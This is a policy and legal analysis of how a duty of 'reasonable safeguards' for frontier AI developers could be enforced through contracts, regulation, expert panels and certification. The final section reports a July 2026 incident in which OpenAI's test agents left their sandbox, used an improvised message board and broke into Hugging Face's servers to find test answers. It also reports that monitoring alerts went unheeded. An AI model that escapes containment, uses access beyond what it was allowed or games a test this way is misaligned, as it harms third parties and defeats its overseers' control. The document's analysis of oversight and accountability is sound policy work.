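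Cheney and colleagues (2006) found that the share of anaesthesia malpractice claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell between 1975 and 2000. But the fall began before the 1986 standards, and they could not link it to the spread of the new monitors. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2005 that anaesthesiologists were paying less for malpractice insurance, after inflation, than they had 20 years earlier. Premiums also depend on insurers' investments and on changes in the law, however, so they are weak evidence that the standards worked.

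Monitoring probably helped, because it lets doctors notice a failing oxygen supply in time to correct it, but nobody has measured how much it helped. Anaesthesiologists adopted the standards without waiting for that measurement. Expert witnesses then had less to disagree about on the points the standards covered. They could check whether the chart showed a blood pressure reading every five minutes, rather than judge for themselves whether the doctor had watched the patient closely enough.

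## Could the term be enforced in an agreement between rival developers?

Frontier developers could also agree on safeguards by contract, much as anaesthesiologists agreed on monitoring standards. A court could probably enforce a mutual promise of "reasonable safeguards" against a developer that did almost nothing, but not reliably against one that fell slightly short. Better drafting would help, especially a term that appoints an expert to decide disputed points before a model's release.

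Suppose two frontier developers, Alder and Birch, promise each other to keep reasonable safeguards on their models, and antitrust law allows the agreement. Each is willing to pay for monitoring if the other does, but neither wants to be the only one. The scholarship and court decisions on vague promises concern ordinary commercial contracts, so all conclusions here about Alder and Birch are inferences from them.

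### What a rival can see and what it can prove

Economists call a fact observable if the parties to a contract can learn it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court at an acceptable cost. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, quote an example from the economist Oliver Hart. Anyone can read Hart's book and judge its quality, but neither he nor his publisher could easily prove in court that it met a set standard, so his royalties depend on sales.

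Alder can test some of Birch's safeguards by sending dangerous requests to Birch's public model and counting how many it refuses. It can't see how Birch monitors the agents working inside its own offices, so a failure there might not be observable unless the contract gave Alder or an outside auditor access. The count of refusals wouldn't prove a breach by itself, because Alder would still have to show how many requests reasonable safeguards would have refused.

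Scott and Triantis agree with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield that verifiability is "a matter of degree", whereas many economists treat a fact as either verifiable or not. A court infers the facts by comparing the evidence that each side brings, and it needs only to find one account more likely than the other.

On this view, a promise to use reasonable safeguards is partly verifiable. Alder could use missing records to prove that Birch released a model without testing it, but would struggle to prove that Birch should have tested for five weeks instead of three.

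A hypothetical example shows how quickly proof gets harder near the threshold for breach. Suppose monitoring is reasonable if it catches at least 60 percent of simulated attackers. After hearing competing experts, the court can only estimate Birch's true rate, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It finds a breach if its estimate is below 60 percent.

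| Birch's true rate | Chance that the court finds a breach |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 84 percent |
| 60 percent | 50 percent |
| 70 percent | 16 percent |

The court almost never misses the gross failure. But if Birch exactly meets the standard, it loses half the time.

### Why firms choose vague terms anyway

Scott and Triantis searched 24,965 contracts in a database and found that 53 percent had terms using the word "reasonable" and 17 percent had terms using "best efforts". Some economists had predicted that firms would avoid terms like these.

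They explain the choice between precise and vague terms as a decision about when to spend money. A precise term costs more to write but less to enforce than a vague one, as with rules and standards in legislation. If a contract requires a widget that weighs ten pounds, the parties can argue only about its weight. If it requires "merchantable quality", they must also argue about whether weight matters, and pay lawyers and experts to do so. But they pay for this only if a dispute arises and they fail to settle it.

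A vague term is also harder to game. If Alder and Birch had agreed on a passing score in one test of resistance to hacking requests, Birch could tune its filters to that test and neglect other attacks. Under a vague term, Birch can't be sure which measures a court will look at, so it has more reason to make the safeguards work.

The other advantage of a vague term is that the court can apply it with hindsight, knowing which of many possible events took place. Hindsight is less suited to safeguards, because Birch has to choose them before release, when it doesn't know which attacks will come. Scott and Triantis warn that hindsight can be a liability when a firm has to perform before the uncertainty is resolved.

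A court can make many mistakes and still give a firm a reason to keep its promise. In one example, a premium finish costs a seller $200 more to produce and is worth $400 more to the buyer, and the seller owes $400 in damages for leaving it off. The court holds the seller liable 75 percent of the time if the finish is ordinary, and less than 25 percent of the time if it is premium. Supplying the premium finish therefore cuts the seller's expected damages by more than $200, which covers the extra production cost. The promise creates $200 of value, so it is worth having even if the trial costs $100.

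Errors have a less predictable effect when performance is a matter of degree, as with monitoring. Suppose the contract fixes damages at $100 million, because Alder would find it hard to prove its losses from Birch's weak safeguards, and Alder always sues. Based on the figures in the table, Birch saves $34 million in expected damages by raising its rate from 50 to 60 percent and another $34 million by raising it to 70 percent, so it might buy more monitoring than either company thinks reasonable.

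If the experts were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of 40 points, improving from 50 to 60 percent would save Birch only about $10 million. Better methods of measuring safeguards would therefore strengthen the promise without a change in its wording.

### How courts have applied efforts clauses

The closest thing courts have dealt with is the efforts clause, a promise to try hard to achieve something. These clauses are common when one company buys another and agrees to pay the former owners more if a product reaches certain milestones. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that few court decisions address them because the parties often settle in private. Those decisions measure the buyer's effort against either its peers' efforts or its own usual practice.

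Comparison with peers worked in *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing* (1978), where Falstaff had promised its "best efforts" to sell another brewer's beer. The judge compared Falstaff's performance with the sales of two brewers of roughly similar size and location, and those figures were easy to get.

It worked less well in a dispute over a drug for inflammation of the oesophagus. Cephalon had bought the drug's developer in 2010 for $250 million, and would owe up to $200 million more if regulators approved this use. It promised to make the efforts that "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise" would make. In the main trial, patients on a placebo also reported feeling better, and the US regulator rejected Cephalon's plans for rescuing the project. Cephalon gave up in 2011, and the former owners sued.

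In 2018, the Delaware Court of Chancery read the clause as an objective test based on similar companies and let the case go to trial. After the trial, Glasscock (2024) found no breach in *Himawan v. Cephalon*. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Opines on Meaning of Commercially Reasonable Efforts* (2024), he considered a comparison with real companies unworkable because none faced the same conditions. He asked instead whether a reasonable company in Cephalon's position would have continued "in its own self-interest". He still found other companies' decisions to abandon drugs after failed clinical trials useful as context. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) affirmed the judgment, adopting the reasons in both of his opinions.

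A defendant can lose under a peer test. In September 2024, the Court of Chancery held that the drug company Alexion had breached a clause that judged its conduct by what a similar company would do. Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million* (2025) describes the damages decision that followed.

The main case on a firm's own practice involved surgical robots. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health in 2019 for $3.4 billion, and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's robots reached milestones. It promised efforts consistent with its "usual practice" for a "priority medical device". Auris's robot, iPlatform, soon had to compete against J&J's in-house robot, Verb. iPlatform won, but J&J then combined the two, although its documents predicted that this would cause delay. Auris's robots met none of the milestones, and Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former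 shareholders.

In *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024), Delaware Vice Chancellor Lori Will compared iPlatform with Velys, an orthopaedic robot and the only priority device that J&J had identified as similar. J&J had paid the Velys team bonuses for quick regulatory approval and had never forced it to merge with a rival project. Will called the breach over iPlatform "obvious from the record". But she found that Fortis had not proved a breach over Monarch, another Auris robot, where J&J had cut back some parts of the programme while favouring others. The two findings fit the distinction between gross and marginal failures.

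Experts mattered less than the technical subject might suggest, and Will relied heavily on J&J's internal messages and presentations. Fortis's expert, Paul Gompers, described how the combination had burdened Auris's managers, but gave no opinion on whether J&J's efforts were commercially reasonable. J&J's expert did, but Will declined to accept much of his testimony because it verged on legal opinion. The expert also conceded that the clause favoured Auris, since J&J's standards were high for the industry.

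On appeal, in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the finding that J&J had broken the efforts clause. It reversed a separate ruling that J&J had an implied duty to seek another kind of approval for iPlatform's first use after the expected route closed. Fortis's law firm, Selendy Gay (2026), puts the final judgment at about $811 million, down from more than $1 billion. The Supreme Court overturns a trial judge's factual findings only for clear error, so a trial judge's mistake about a technical matter may well be permanent.

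### Which test would suit Alder and Birch?

A comparison with peers would probably fail if the companies that signed the agreement made up most of the industry. If Alder and Birch both stopped monitoring, each could defend itself by pointing to the other. Companies outside the agreement might have weaker models or different customers, so a court could reject them as comparators, as Glasscock did in *Himawan*.

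His replacement test would cause a worse problem, because it would require only what a reasonable developer would do in its own self-interest. Alder and Birch signed the agreement because self-interest might lead each of them to skimp on safeguards, so a court applying that test would remove most of the promise's value. The two developers could avoid this by stating in the agreement that each must act as if its rivals were taking the same precautions.

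A breach is easier to prove if each company is compared with its own usual practice, because the evidence is in its records. But this standard favors companies with weak safeguards. Suppose Alder normally scans every request to its model and Birch scans one in ten. If Alder cut back to half of its requests, it would breach the clause while still scanning five times the share that Birch does. A company that expected to sign such a clause would also have a reason to lower its standards first.

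Auris avoided this difficulty because J&J's habits were good and the contract referred to *priority* devices. Developers could similarly promise to protect every powerful model as well as their best-protected one. A rival could then have asked why the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, and experts would not have needed to agree on what the whole industry should do. The clause would still be weak against a company that protected none of its models well.

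### Drafting a better promise

Alder and Birch could list some minimum measures and add a general clause. For example, they might promise to test each model for hacking ability before release, keep records of what their AI agents do, and use other reasonable safeguards. Taco Bell's franchise contract takes this approach, combining "best efforts" with duties such as attending training courses and keeping set opening hours. Listing specific measures would reduce the risk that a court finds the promise too indefinite to enforce.

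When a contract lists examples of a general term, courts tend to limit the term to things that resemble those examples. In a Missouri case, a lease let the landlord end it "for good cause" and gave examples such as unpaid rent and serious damage. The court held that keeping a dog didn't count. Alder and Birch should therefore write "including but not limited to" before their list. Experts already agree on the kinds of measure that belong in the list, but they would also have to agree on amounts. Otherwise, Birch could satisfy a duty to monitor by scanning one request in a thousand.

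The developers could name an outside standard instead of writing their own, but that standard may stop being useful. A contract between Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a published oil price. After the government regulated oil prices in the 1970s, the published price no longer followed the market, and a court declined to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis suggest adding words such as "any other appropriate index" to the contract. For AI, the larger difficulty is finding a standard precise enough to name. Referring to NIST's framework would resolve little disagreement, because the framework sets no thresholds. Researchers would need to produce a test that measures real protection, and an organisation would need to keep it up to date.

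The contract could also shift the burden of proof. Normally Alder, as the plaintiff, would have to show that Birch's safeguards were inadequate, even though Birch holds the records. If Birch had to prove they were adequate, its failure to produce good evidence would count against it. Scott and Triantis found no direct authority on whether courts would enforce terms that shift the burden, but they expected courts to accept reasonable ones. Companies already use such terms in contracts that protect directors from legal costs.

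Shifting the burden of proof can penalize a careful company. In another of their examples, keeping a promise costs $100, breaking it costs $105 in damages, and proving performance costs $10. A company that has to prove performance would spend $110 to comply, so breaking the promise is cheaper. Birch would also need a scientifically accepted way to show that its safeguards were good enough. Without one, Birch would lose the close cases that Alder would otherwise have lost, and the court would be no better at telling good monitoring from bad.

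The remaining option is to let an agreed expert decide. Builders and property owners have long done this by making the final payment depend on an architect's certificate. The architect knows more about construction than a judge does and has a reputation for fairness to protect. Courts usually presume that the certificate is right unless someone shows fraud, bias or mistake. But in *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), the court ordered the owner to pay even though the architect had refused to certify the house because of an apparently trivial defect.

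Alder and Birch could give an expert a narrow technical question, such as whether Birch's monitoring meets the agreed standard, or send the whole dispute to an arbitrator with technical knowledge. The wording of their agreement would determine which disputes go to the expert or arbitrator. In 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a merger agreement's dispute-resolution clause covered claims for breach (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Breach Claims Covered By ADR Provision*, 2026). Either arrangement could let an outsider inspect Birch's systems without showing them to Alder.

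This remedy needs the least agreement among scientists, because the two companies only have to accept the judgment of one person or panel. That judgment would be final but might not be accurate, since an expert can't measure what the field has no way to measure. But an expert can decide before release, which a court seldom does. If Birch planned to scan one request in ten, the expert could tell it to scan more while it still had time to change the system. Alder and Birch would first have to find a qualified expert who worked for neither company.

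## How could the duty be made more definite?

Courts could appoint neutral experts, private bodies could certify developers, or governments and companies could agree on official standards. Any of these would clarify who decides which safeguards are reasonable. But whoever decides also needs to know which safeguards work, and only some versions of these proposals would help anyone find out. Data security is a useful precedent because American companies that hold personal data have had to provide "reasonable security" for about two decades, and few laws specify what that means.

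### How "reasonable security" became clearer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, polices data security under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the computers of the hotel group Wyndham three times and stole payment card details from more than 619,000 customers. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required.

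A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). According to National Law Review, the court held that Wyndham was entitled to notice of the general standard in the statute but not of specific security practices. The standard calls for a cost-benefit analysis that includes the probability and size of the harm, much like the Hand formula.

The facts made the court's decision easier. National Law Review's *Third Circuit Says FTC Can Regulate Corporate Cybersecurity Policies* points out that the FTC accused Wyndham of having almost no real security, not merely weak security. The court thought Wyndham was on notice after the second attack at the latest. A frontier developer that did no testing could expect the same ruling, but one that tested too little would have a better argument.

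The FTC lost its next major case because its order was too vague. LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, prohibited file-sharing software, but someone installed LimeWire on its billing manager's computer. The program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people to a network that millions used. The FTC then ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

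Another federal appeals court threw out the order. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had left out some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need *x*, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The judge can't tell from the order which expert is right, so the FTC can't prove a violation. If the judge ordered LabMD to add *x* anyway, the FTC could come back for *y* and then *z*, and the judge would end up managing the company.

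Tjoflat's reasoning was narrower than the argument that a court can't find a breach until experts agree. He traced the FTC's standard to the law of negligence and assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD had fallen short of it. He objected to the FTC's order, because a company that disobeys one can face penalties of up to $41,484 a day. In his example, the FTC also needed clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a victim seeking compensation needs. He suggested that a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs would have been easy to enforce.

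An injunction requiring a frontier developer to "use reasonable safeguards" would probably fail for the same reason. A judge could enforce an order to scan every request for signs of malware, but the state would first have to show that this was the right measure.

Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements contained similar wording, so the decision put them in doubt too. The law firm expected the FTC to tailor future orders to the specific failings it found. The agency then began writing more detailed orders, which typically required measures such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption.

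### Lists of controls in California and Ohio

Kamala Harris, then California's Attorney General, tried to define a minimum in advance. In a February 2016 report on data breaches, she endorsed 20 controls published by the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit. She wrote that an organization lacks reasonable security if it fails to implement all the controls relevant to it. One control is to keep an inventory of software and stop unauthorized programs from running. An expert could have checked whether LabMD did that without judging its security as a whole.

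Harris's report was not binding law, and experts could still disagree about which controls were relevant to a particular company. But the experts had a list to start from, and a company that ignored the list would find it harder to claim that it had been given no guidance.

Since November 2018, Ohio has given a company sued in tort over a data breach a defence if it maintained a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as the Center for Internet Security's controls or NIST's cybersecurity framework. If the publisher revises a framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Experts can still disagree about whether a programme "reasonably" conforms, but they can compare it with a published text.

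California's list mainly helps victims, because leaving out a listed control counts against the company. Ohio's law does not require companies to follow a framework but rewards those that do, so it mainly helps companies. A state could adopt both approaches for AI, but its choice of list would matter much more under Ohio's, because a court there would have to excuse a company that followed a weak list, whereas a California court could still require more.

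There is little evidence that either approach made data safer. The number of known breaches depends on whether companies detect and report them, and companies that adopt a framework may already have been more careful. Certification can also miss serious weaknesses. Assessors certified in September 2013 that the retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard, and about two months later hackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it.

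The best evidence concerns state laws that required companies to disclose breaches but didn't define reasonable security. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average. The laws gave companies a reason to avoid embarrassing breaches and produced records of what went wrong. Harris's report drew on 657 breaches that companies had disclosed over four years.

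AI safety has no comparable record. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These reports should help specialists list controls for failures that happen fairly often, such as agents escaping from test environments. They will help much less with catastrophes, which are too rare to provide hundreds of cases to learn from.

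### Neutral experts

In federal court, a judge can appoint an expert whom neither side has hired. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the parties may suggest candidates, question the expert before trial and cross-examine them in front of the jury. The parties can still call their own experts. Judges rarely appoint such experts. When the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges for a 1993 study, only about a fifth of those who replied had ever appointed one.

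The best-known use of court-appointed experts came in the litigation over silicone breast implants. In the 1990s, thousands of women sued manufacturers, claiming the implants had caused lupus and other diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Some juries awarded millions of dollars before researchers had published much on the question. The largest manufacturer, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

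In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating the federal cases, appointed a panel of four scientists from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. Both sides submitted research and put questions to them. The panel reviewed the published evidence, and its epidemiologist pooled the results of earlier studies in a new statistical analysis. After about two years, the panel reported finding no convincing evidence that implants caused the diseases. Its members then recorded testimony on video for use in trials around the country.

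The report greatly weakened the remaining claims, but Dow Corning had already agreed that year to a settlement plan worth about $3.2 billion. The women's lawyers discovered that one panel member had financial dealings with a manufacturer while serving, but Pointer refused to disqualify him.

The panel did create some knowledge, because its pooled analysis was more informative than any single study. It could pool studies only because other researchers had already compared thousands of women with and without implants. Its question, whether silicone causes disease, was also factual. Whether a safeguard was reasonable depends on its cost and on how careful companies ought to be, which scientists have no special authority to decide.

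A panel could still answer part of the question in an AI case. In the invented worm case, the two sides' experts disagreed by a factor of a hundred about how much monitoring would have reduced the risk. If the court gave a panel the developer's records of 1,000 malicious requests, and the panel found that the missing monitor would have flagged 700 of them, the monitor's catch rate would be about 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Neither side's expert could easily have obtained that figure alone.

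This would not settle the case, because the developer's expert had argued that a criminal who was blocked would use another company's model. The panel could test whether rival models of the time would have written the worm, if their makers had kept the old versions and the court could get access to them. The panel could not determine what this criminal would have done next, so the jury would still have to judge that, but the experts would have much less left to dispute.

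Delay would also be a bigger problem in AI. Breast implants didn't change while the panel was working, but a frontier model can be obsolete in less than two years. Neutral members would be hard to find too, because so many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or taken money from one. And where there are no records to test and no studies to pool, a panel can only replace two partisan opinions with a neutral one that is less biased but no better informed.

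### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would take the question away from juries in many cases. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he objects that "judges and juries with no particular expertise" would otherwise write the first serious standards for frontier AI, in whatever cases came before them. He fears that one bad ruling could set back the whole American industry. He also compares AI developers to phone companies, which don't have to compensate the victims when a customer commits fraud by phone.

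His proposal would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to set standards for AI safety and security.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which audits it every year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
3. People harmed by a user's misuse of a certified developer's models can no longer sue the developer in tort.
4. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws the certificate.
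5. The commission can cancel the licence of a private body that has been negligent itself.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, took a similar approach. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes it as shielding developers from liability if they comply with third-party standards, even if those standards are not part of the law. Fathom, an organisation where Ball is a fellow, promotes private certifiers under the name "independent verification organisations". It argues that AI will have changed so much by the time a case reaches trial that companies will learn little from the verdict about what reasonable care requires. It wants experts to keep the standards up to date, but also injured people to be able to take their cases to court.

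Those two aims conflict in the worm case. Because a criminal misused the model, Ball's proposal would let victims recover damages from a certified developer only if they proved conduct at least as bad as gross negligence. The cases left for the courts would involve gross failures, about which experts agree most readily, but victims of ordinary carelessness would bear their own losses.

Ball's protection doesn't cover harm from a developer's internal use of a model, and he gives the example of a model that escapes from a test environment. If a developer's own agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face, caused damage, a court would still have to decide what reasonable care required. Experts agree less about monitoring internal agents than about monitoring customers, so certification would leave the courts with one of the least settled questions.

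A weak standard could also leave developers with no reason to do more than it requires. Suppose a certifier accepts monitoring that scans one request in ten. Scanning every request would cost another $18 million and prevent $50 million of expected damage. In an ordinary negligence suit, the developer could be liable for scanning only one in ten. With a certificate, it can save the $18 million and leave other people to bear the expected damage.

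The certifier could raise its standard, but developers could then switch to a more lenient certifier. Ball's main safeguard against this is that if the commission cancels a certifier's licence, every developer it certified loses protection, which gives careful companies a reason to avoid a lax certifier. This would work less well if one certifier covered most of the industry, because the commission might hesitate to expose all the leading companies to lawsuits at once. And if developers lost protection only for harm that occurred after the cancellation, the victims whose losses revealed the problem would still have no claim.

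Capture could happen through staff as well as fees. Ball expects that certifiers would need to recruit some staff from frontier developers, and these recruits may still own shares in their former employers. He suggests making them sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. These limits would worsen the shortage of qualified independent auditors that AI Frontiers reports. AI Frontiers also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without making their systems safer.

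Ball offers a milder version that would avoid some of these problems. For harms above a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, the law could merely presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Victims of the $10 billion worm could then try to show that the certifier's standard was out of date. They would need an expert to do so, but that expert would have a definite standard to criticise.

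In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball considered an arrangement closer to Ohio's. Companies or a standards body would write best practices, and any developer that met them would be protected. A start-up that thought it had a better method could ignore them and rely on its insurance. He also acknowledged that nobody yet has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risks. Certifiers would therefore start with much the same gaps in knowledge as expert witnesses.

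Certifiers might fill some of those gaps. A certifier would see several developers' records, could run the same test on each developer, and might learn which monitoring systems catch the most attacks. Ball hopes that competing certifiers will develop new methods, including AI systems that write evaluations and check compliance automatically. Others would benefit only if certifiers published what they learned, but a certifier competing for customers may prefer to keep its best tests private.

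Competition between certifiers would provide little evidence about which standard best prevents catastrophes. Suppose a developer following one certifier's standard has a 1.2 percent chance each year of enabling a catastrophic attack, and a similar developer following another's has a 0.2 percent chance. There is about an 87 percent chance that neither developer would enable such an attack in ten years. The two certifiers would then have identical safety records, even though the yearly risk under one standard was six times the risk under the other.

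### Official standards in Europe and the United States

The European Union has gone furthest in writing an official standard for frontier models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how they can do so. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties or risk fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The European Commission was due to gain the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

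Parts of the Code are definite. A developer that signed the safety chapter must report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Both its own staff and outside evaluators must normally test its model. But each developer defines for itself how much risk is acceptable, subject to review by the Commission's AI Office. The Code therefore resembles the developers' own safety frameworks, which have similar procedures but different thresholds.

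An American court wouldn't be bound by the Code, but an expert could cite it as evidence that outside testing is practical and that several leading developers have accepted it. The incident reports may be more valuable in the long run, because they could give the AI Office a record of failures across companies, like the one California got from breach-disclosure laws. Experts in a lawsuit could use that record only if the Office published it or a court obtained it.

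In the United States, NIST is the obvious body to write a standard, and Ohio already relies on its cybersecurity framework. Little would be gained if a legislature gave the same status to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, because that framework lets each company choose its own measures and thresholds. NIST's research on measurement may matter more. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and studies how to evaluate them. If the center developed a reliable way to measure how many attackers a monitor stops, legislatures, certifiers and expert witnesses could use it.

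### The White House accord

The most recent American attempt relies on the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

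- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It creates no legal requirements, though it acknowledges that lawmakers might eventually write its measures into law.

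The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
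| 31 December 2026 | Announce which technical controls it plans to introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The commitments are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

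The accord also leaves open who may do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. A writer from another auditing firm, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The gap they describe is real, though both firms stand to gain from rules that favour established auditors.

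The order against LabMD was more specific on this point, requiring an outside assessment every two years and naming the professional certificates an assessor had to hold. Tjoflat still found the order unenforceable, because requiring a qualified assessor didn't establish what the company's security programme had to contain. Filling the gap Desai describes would make audits more trustworthy, but it likewise wouldn't establish how much monitoring is enough.

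Audits could still produce useful knowledge if auditors test the safeguards instead of only checking that a policy exists. Desai cites a new joint service from the American accountants' professional body and the AI certification company AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. An auditor that ran the same simulated attacks every quarter could show whether a developer's monitoring was getting better or worse. Evaluators embedded in a company, with access much like an employee's, could also examine how it supervises its own agents, which customers and rivals can't see.

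Such findings would be valuable evidence in a lawsuit, which gives developers a reason to keep the audits narrow, as Ramakrishnan's argument about disclosure suggests. The deadlines do not guarantee that an evaluator will have enough access or the freedom to report bad news, both of which Desai says an evaluator needs.

The January standards could more directly affect what courts expect. Each company will set its own minimum, so the six standards may differ as much as the companies' safety frameworks do, and the threat of lawsuits gives each company a reason to set its minimum low. But if all six standards required monitoring of internal agents, for example, an expert could testify that the largest American developers regarded such monitoring as a minimum by January 2027. A developer that didn't do it would then have trouble arguing that the requirement was unreasonable. The expert would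 need to see the standards, though, and the published commitments don't require the companies to release them.

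## What would experts have to show in California's case against OpenAI?

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. The state could prove much of its case from ordinary computer-security practice and OpenAI's records. It would need expert evidence from AI safety science mainly to show that the danger continues and what OpenAI should do about it.

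### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Much of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The company was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the sandbox and searched for the test's answers at Hugging Face.

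They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
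| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of a supporting service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
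| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, and announces this the next day |

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), also investigated, spending a total of six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the earlier warnings and the alert on 19 July, so the state would need OpenAI's internal records to show how the company responded to them.

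### California's claims and OpenAI's response

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not for negligence. The state is seeking court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged violations, but not compensation for Hugging Face.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the state can't name anyone who was fooled. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares. California courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable mainly by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. This test resembles the Hand formula, so experts would face many of the same questions as in a negligence suit.

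Experts would probably testify before a judge without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury in the state's unfair competition cases, and judges also normally decide suits to end a nuisance. The fear of alarming jurors, which counted against one of Stuart Russell's opinions in *Musk v. Altman*, would therefore matter much less.

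California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It also alleges that during testing OpenAI deliberately removed protections that it uses in its public products, and that the test environment was "flawed and exploitable".

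He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively, and then missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Fifteen state attorneys general had made a similar argument on 4 August in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which described OpenAI as "on notice" because of earlier red flags.

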